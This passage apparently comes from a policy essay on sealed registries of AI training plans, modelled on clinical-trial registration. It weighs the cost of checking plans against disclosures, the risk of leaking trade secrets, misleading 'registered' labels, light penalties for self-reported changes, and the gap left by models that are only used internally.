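Sealing a plan takes almost no time or money, but checking one can take a lot of both. The longest check in COMPare took seven hours. If comparing a plan with the company's disclosures took ten times as long, checking two plans a year from each of six companies would take 840 hours, or about half a year's work for one person. Only rerunning training requires chips and specialists. A regulator could start with the comparisons and a few reruns, and spend more if they reveal a problem.

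McKernon and colleagues warn that a registry could leak trade secrets or hazardous information, such as the location of data centres and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Sealing the entries greatly reduces this risk until someone opens them. Opened entries expose the same secrets to the regulator as an ordinary registry would, so the regulator should read them at the developer's site where possible and keep only its conclusions.

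A register could also make people too confident. A patient who reads that a trial was registered may assume that the researchers reported what they had planned, but in COMPare's sample that assumption was usually wrong. The public entry for each model should therefore not just say "registered", but show whether the developer has only filed a plan, has opened it, or has also passed a log check or a rerun.

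Honest developers would do most of the paperwork, and some would be falsely accused. If training plans prove as hard to follow as trial protocols, most filings would contain a discrepancy, and fining each one heavily would lead companies to write plans too vague to violate. Penalties should therefore be light when a developer reports a change itself, even late. Regulators will also make mistakes. Goldacre and colleagues miscoded two outcomes and found out only because they had published all their working online, where the trials' researchers could contest it. A developer should likewise see the evidence and be able to respond before the regulator publishes a finding.

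The rules would still not bind a company that never files. The 2024 proposal relies mainly on customers to refuse unregistered models. This could work well for models on sale, since large businesses would demand proof of registration in their contracts. But a model that a company uses only internally has no customers to check it.
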